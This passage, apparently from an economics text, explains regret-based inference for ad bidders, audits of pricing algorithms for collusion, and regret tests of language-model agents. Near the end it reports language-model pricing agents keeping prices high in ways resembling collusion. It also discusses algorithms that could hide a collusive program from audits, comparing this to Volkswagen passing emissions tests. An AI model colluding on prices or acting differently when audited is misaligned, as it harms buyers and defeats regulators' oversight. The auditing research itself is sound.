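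It is also hard to tell from a short experiment whether people get used to a shift. In Erev and colleagues' original reference-point model, the player's standard moves 1% of the way towards each payoff that exceeds it, so it takes about 70 rounds to cover half the distance to a new, higher level of payoffs. In their experiments, each person stayed in one payoff condition throughout. Changing the level of payoffs halfway through a long session, after people had learned the task, would show whether the shift disturbs their choices and how long the disturbance lasts.

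## Testing bidders and software agents for low regret

To measure a player's regret, a researcher must know what the player's other actions would have earned. In a laboratory game, the experimenter can calculate this because they set the payoffs. In a market, the researcher often sees what people do but not what the results are worth to them. The best-known studies of online advertisers therefore assume low regret and use that assumption to estimate payoffs. Researchers can test whether the assumption holds in experiments and simulations with known payoffs.

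### Inferring what a click is worth

When someone enters a search query, an auction determines which advertisements appear and in what order. In the common "generalized second-price" auction, each advertiser bids an amount per click, and the search engine ranks advertisers by their bid times a quality score. For each click, an advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept the same position. Advertisers often do better by bidding less than a click is worth to them, so a bid does not directly reveal the click's value to the advertiser.

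Older methods assume that the bids are in equilibrium and work backwards to the values. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that each advertiser has low external regret. Let v be the value of a click. For any fixed bid b, let ΔP(b) be the change in the average number of clicks if the advertiser had always bid b, and ΔC(b) the change in the average payment. An advertiser's regret is at most ε if, for every b,

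v × ΔP(b) ≤ ΔC(b) + ε

Suppose an advertiser's results per 1,000 searches, and those of two fixed bids, are as follows:

| Bids | Clicks | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Actual, varying bids | 100 | $50 |
| Always the high bid | 140 | $90 |
| Always the low bid | 60 | $24 |

The high bid would have brought 40 more clicks for $40 more, so an advertiser without regret must value a click at no more than $1. The low bid would have saved $26 and lost 40 clicks, so a click must be worth at least $0.65. If we allow a regret of $4 per 1,000 searches, the range widens to $0.55 to $1.10. Each alternative bid rules out some pairs of click value v and regret ε. Nekipelov and colleagues call the remaining pairs the rationalizable set, which is always convex.

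Some records are inconsistent with zero regret whatever the value of a click. If the low bid had cost only $6, zero regret would require a click to be worth at least $1.10 and at most $1. The smallest possible regret is then $2, at a value of $1.05, because the advertiser could have bought the same 100 clicks for $48 by using the high bid half the time and the low bid the other half. A researcher can therefore partly test the assumption of low regret without knowing the advertiser's value.

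The method requires knowing what the bidder would have gotten by bidding differently, which the search engine can calculate from the competing bids. It also assumes that the bidder's value for a click stays the same. Dropping the equilibrium assumption loses little precision. With N sampled auctions, the error shrinks about as fast as (log N / N)^(1/3), compared with N^(−1/3) for an equilibrium method under similar conditions.

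Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They chose nine accounts from one industry whose owners changed bids up to several times an hour and so probably used software. Each account had many listings with separate bids. For each listing, they estimated the value as the one that made regret smallest as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. In a typical account, about 30% of listings had practically no regret, or negative regret. The regrets of the other listings were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40%. The average bid was about 60% of the estimated value.

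Nekipelov and colleagues think the listings with higher regret were still in a learning phase. They may be right, but a single week of data cannot distinguish a slow learner from a poor one. The percentages are also lower limits, because the method picks the value that gives the advertiser the lowest regret.

### Bidders whose values are known

Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the low-regret assumption on 120 people who bid in simulated auctions. Each group of five competed for five advertising positions in 1,500 auctions, one per second for 25 minutes, and could change their bids at any time. The experimenters randomly gave each member of a group a different value per click (21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins). Half of the groups used the second-price rule and half used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, under which bidding one's true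 value is best whatever the others do.

The bidders did not settle into an equilibrium, and they changed their bids more often as time went on, but their regret fell. In the second half of the session, bidders in each version of the auction together earned 10% to 20% less than they would have with the best fixed bids. The shortfall was less than 6% for bidders with the highest value and more than 50% for those with the lowest. Low-value bidders had little to earn, so their shortfall in coins was smaller than the percentage suggests.

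Since the values were random, the difference cannot come from the kind of person who had a low value. Nisan and Noti suggest that low-value bidders were frustrated by repeatedly getting the worst positions, which is where sensible bidding put them, and bid too much to try to win. Outside the laboratory, such bidders can leave. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) uses regret-based inference to test whether advertisers would have done better by following the platform's recommended bids, and its data include many short-lived advertisers. Studying only the advertisers who stay may therefore understate the regret among everyone who tried.

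A bidder in a second-price auction can in principle earn more by varying their bids than with any fixed bid, but over the second half, none of the 60 people in those auctions earned more than their best fixed bid would have. They reduced their regret but didn't find a way to exploit the changes in one another's bids.

Nisan and Noti knew the true values, so they could also check how accurately the regret method inferred them. Under the VCG rule, the method's error was 23.4%, the same as from taking a person's average bid as their value. Under the second-price rule, its error was 25.5%, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two equilibrium methods, and only the difference from the 30.6% was statistically significant. The regret method's weaker assumption therefore did not reduce accuracy, but its estimates were still not very accurate.

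The method's largest errors were for the people who departed most from low regret. In the second-price auctions, it overestimated the lowest value, 21 coins, by 37% on average, giving about 29. A bid that is too high for a click worth 21 coins may be sensible for one worth 29, so researchers who don't know the true value can mistake overbidding for a higher value.

In a second paper, *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, Nisan and Noti (2017) assume only that lower regret is more likely. Their estimate averages all candidate values, weighting each in proportion to e^(−λ × regret), where λ measures how strongly people avoid regret.

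Their example is from an experiment by Selten and Chmura in which people played a two-action game 200 times. The row player earned an unknown amount x from Up against Left and 0 from Up against Right, while Down earned 9 and 10. The players chose Up and Left in 7% of rounds, Up and Right in 4%, Down and Left in 61%, and Down and Right in 28%. The row player's regret depends on x:

| Candidate x | Actual average payoff | Best fixed action | Regret | Weight with λ = 3 |
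|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.99 | Down, 9.32 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 13 | 9.20 | Down, 9.32 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 9.41 | Up, 10.88 | 1.47 | 0.01 |

Among whole numbers, regret is smallest at x = 13, but it rises slowly below 13 and steeply above it. A somewhat careless player's x is therefore more likely to be below 13 than above it. The weighted average is 10.2, and the true x was 10. At x = 10, the player's regret was almost three times what the smallest-regret method would have reported.

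The new method did better in both sets of experiments. These are the root-mean-square errors, a measure of typical error that gives large errors extra weight:

| Data | Equilibrium methods | Smallest regret | Quantal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 sessions of two-action games | 3.41 | 3.25 | 2.29 |
| Ad auctions, VCG rule | 6.46 | 6.26 | 4.22 |
| Ad auctions, second-price rule | 9.73 and 9.87 | 8.02 | 5.09 |

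People's behavior contains information about regret, but treating people as regret minimizers discards some of that information. In two-action games, the smallest-regret estimate is the same as the equilibrium estimate, except for rounding to whole numbers.

### Predicting the next bid

Knowing an advertiser's value and that it has low regret is not enough to predict its bids, because many sequences of bids have low regret. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, therefore also estimated a rule for how bidders update their bids. They used two weeks of Bing data on several thousand bidders for 13 keywords. They estimated each bidder's value with the quantal method, assuming low regret, and then fitted several update rules to the bids.

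One rule, gradient play, changed the bid in proportion to the slope of the last hour's profit. With a slope of 0.2 and a step size of 0.5, a bid of 1 becomes 1.1. Other rules chose the best reply to the last hour or to the whole record, and some added a penalty for large bids or large changes.

Noti and Syrgkanis tested the rules in two ways. In the first, they fitted the rules to the first 90% of each bidder's hours and predicted the rest. In the second, they fitted the rules to bids made at night and predicted those made on days when the bidder bid significantly more. The table shows average errors as a percentage of the actual bid. The errors are comparable only within a column, because the predicted sequences differed in length.

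| Method | Similar conditions | Night to day |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient play | 12.0 | 16.5 |
| Best reply to the last hour, with a penalty for large changes | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Best reply to the whole record | 23.8 | 16.8 |
| Halfway to the best reply to the last hour | 25.3 | 17.7 |
| Best reply to the last hour | 27.4 | 19.7 |
| Random forest using only the last two bids | 10.4 | 20.3 |

The random forest, a standard machine-learning method that uses no theory of what bidders want, predicted best while conditions stayed similar. When conditions changed, rules that respond to payoffs did better. This supports the idea that bidders react to payoffs gradually, but it does not measure their regret. The differences among the rules also nearly disappeared. The halfway rule, which Noti and Syrgkanis do not count as no-regret, had an error only 1.2 percentage points higher than gradient play, and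 the confidence intervals overlapped.

Predictions also improved when Noti and Syrgkanis assumed that bidders value the visibility of their advertisements as well as profit from clicks. The median error under similar conditions fell from 9.3% to 7.8%. If bidders do want visibility, a calculation based only on clicks would count some of their deliberate spending as regret. Uncertainty about what people value also complicated the laboratory tests with shifted payoffs.

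### Auditing pricing algorithms

Current US law generally requires evidence of an explicit agreement to establish collusion, but simulated pricing algorithms have reached high prices without communicating. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose low regret as a legal standard for sellers who set prices with software. Regulators would test each seller's data for swap regret, which the paper calls calibrated regret. A seller with vanishing swap regret is close to choosing the best reply to the market, given whatever information its prices reveal. Any seller can meet this standard regardless of what its competitors do, and the regulator does not need to read the algorithm's code.

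External regret would be too weak a standard, as an example with two sellers shows. Their costs are 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's values for the two products are random numbers between 0 and 1. Competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose instead that both sellers normally charge 0.66, but the first can recognize buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less and charges them 0.3.

The first seller then earns about 0.178 per buyer, slightly more than the 0.177 the best single price would earn, so it has no external regret. But it would gain about 0.013 per buyer by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66. Swap regret includes this gain because it is calculated separately for the rounds at each price, so the benefit of the discount for low-value buyers can't offset the loss from charging everyone else too much.

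*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs a case without private information. One seller uses a mean-based rule, which favours prices that have earned the most on average, and the other leads it towards high prices. Both sellers have vanishing external regret and earn more than in any correlated equilibrium. They could not both have vanishing swap regret, because the record of prices would then approach a correlated equilibrium.

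*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* shows that prices can still be high if only one seller has vanishing swap regret. The audit would pass that seller, which is the follower, and fail the leader.

The refined audit works in four steps:

1. Record the price posted in each round, the sales, and the probability the algorithm gave to every price.
2. Estimate sales at each price from the posted price's sales and probability, using the same correction as learners who see only their own payoffs. If the algorithm gave a price no chance at all, use the estimate for the next lower price that it might have posted, since raising a price does not increase sales.
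3. For each price, find the replacement that would have raised profit most, and add up these gains.
4. Repeat the calculation for every plausible cost, keep the smallest total, add a margin for sampling error, and compare the result with a threshold.

Step 2 is deliberately pessimistic so that a seller cannot pass the audit by never trying the prices that would reveal its regret. But the estimates need a lot of data. Suppose there are ten price levels up to a maximum of 1, and each price the algorithm might post has a probability of at least 2%. Suppose also that the audit should pass sellers with regret up to 0.01 and fail those with regret above 0.02, with a 5% chance of error. Under the bound in the 2025 paper, the audit would need about 43 billion rounds. Fewer may be enough in practice, but Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits markets with very frequent sales.

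Step 4 creates another difficulty, which the 2025 paper demonstrates with Q-learning. This algorithm keeps a running estimate of each price's long-run profit. In each of 100 simulations, two sellers with the same costs as before used it for a million rounds. It chose a random price 1% of the time and otherwise the price with the highest estimate. Prices usually settled at 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 and 0.55 of the most profitable correlated equilibrium on the price grid.

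The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the regulator knew its cost and pass if the regulator considered 0.3 plausible. The result changes because the most profitable price rises with cost. Against a competitor's price of 0.65, it is 0.52 for a seller with a cost of 0.1 and 0.60 for one with a cost of about 0.26. The algorithm seems to behave sensibly if one assumes the wrong payoffs, as do the people who overbid for clicks.

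Here the researchers observed regret instead of assuming it, and it was not low at the true cost. The algorithm was not designed to collude. In his review, Hartline distinguishes two ways Q-learning can lead to high prices. If it remembers the previous round, it can learn a pattern like tit-for-tat. Without that memory, it can misestimate the profits from different prices, because it treats the market as stable even though its competitor is also learning.

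Both kinds fail the audit, and so would a seller who sets a high price out of ignorance. The audit therefore tests for competitive behavior, and a seller can fail it without having colluded in any ordinary sense. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good pricing algorithms are readily available, so a firm has little business reason to use one that does not optimize.

The low-regret standard also penalizes foresight. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce, test their beliefs about one another, and explore less when they expect higher profits. If the firms are patient enough and can remember and monitor enough, every outcome that persists in the long run gives each firm more than the competitive profit. The paper does not measure regret, but a firm that restricts output to avoid retaliation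 gives up profit today, and an audit of single rounds would count that lost profit as regret.

Policy regret is a measure that takes competitors' reactions into account. Hartline and colleagues reject it for regulation because it would allow exactly these outcomes. That is a sensible choice for a regulator who wants low prices. But rejecting policy regret when judging whether a learning rule is plausible brings back the objection that regret penalizes a player for thinking ahead.

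### Language models as players

Software agents built on language models need not follow any explicit learning rule, so whether they have low regret has to be tested. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured the regret of models including GPT-4 in repeated decision problems and games. Regret often grew slowly enough to look like that of a no-regret learner, although nobody had trained the models for this. But GPT-4 failed in some simple cases. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these failures are weak evidence about current models.

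Park and colleagues offered a possible explanation for the successes. If the people whose decisions appear in the training data choose actions with high past payoffs, with some noise, a model that imitates them can end up behaving like a known no-regret rule. They also proposed training models directly to reduce regret. In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* (2025), Park, Chen and colleagues extended this idea by having a model attempt a decision problem several times, fine-tuning it on the attempts with the lowest regret, and repeating the process.

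Low regret after such training does not show that language models tend towards it on their own. Selecting the best attempts can also reward luck. If each attempt consists of ten choices between two actions, a model that chooses at random will pick the better action at least eight times in about 5% of attempts. Tests of a trained model therefore need new problems, preferably with payoffs that change in ways the training did not include.

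Short tests are also hard to interpret. With two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 25 rounds, the bound given earlier for multiplicative weights allows a total regret of about 4.2, or 0.17 per round. A model whose regret stayed at 0.1 per round would be within the bound but would never meet the no-regret standard.

Low regret in one setting also does not guarantee low regret in another. Hartline cites work by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in which pricing agents built on language models kept prices high in ways that resemble learned collusion. An agent might do well on isolated decision problems and still keep prices high when it faces the same competitor repeatedly.

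### Why a low-regret record does not identify the rule

Regret is measured on a record of play, so finding low regret doesn't show that the player follows a no-regret rule, which must keep regret low against every possible opponent. A seller who always charges the same price has no regret if that price happens to be best, but may not be learning at all.

Even when players do learn, a test for low regret may not show whether they use a no-regret rule. In the earlier example, A has a higher payoff than B for 100 units of time, and the payoffs then swap for another 100. The replicator and Smith players both soon settle on A. After the swap, the Smith player quickly moves to B, while the replicator player stays with A almost until the end. Both earn at least as much as the best fixed action, so neither has positive regret, yet only the replicator dynamic is a no-regret rule. The two records differ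 in when the players switch, which a test for low regret does not measure.

In the 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues prove a stronger result for rules that randomize. A seller's algorithm could secretly flip a coin before the first round, then run either a collusive or a competitive program forever. The record shows only the program that ran, so no amount of data from that run can reveal the algorithm's expected regret, which averages over both programs. They therefore define non-collusion by what happened in the run, so a seller whose coin selected the competitive program passes.

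To identify a player's learning rule, a researcher would first need to know the payoffs, because otherwise they could not tell a mistake from a preference. They would then need to change the payoffs at times when the candidate rules would lead to different choices, as in the example with A and B. Changing the non-strategic payoffs could distinguish rules that ignore them from rules that respond to them. Predicting choices in a new sequence is a harder test than fitting past choices, because a flexible rule can fit almost any single record.

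Researchers can restart the same program many times and record its choice probabilities, which would expose the hidden coin. They can't do this with people, who remember the previous session, so they have to compare different people, who may be using different rules. A program may still behave differently in situations that nobody thought to test. Hartline and colleagues make this point about testing pricing algorithms before release, citing Volkswagen, whose cars passed emissions tests that did not reflect how they performed on the road.
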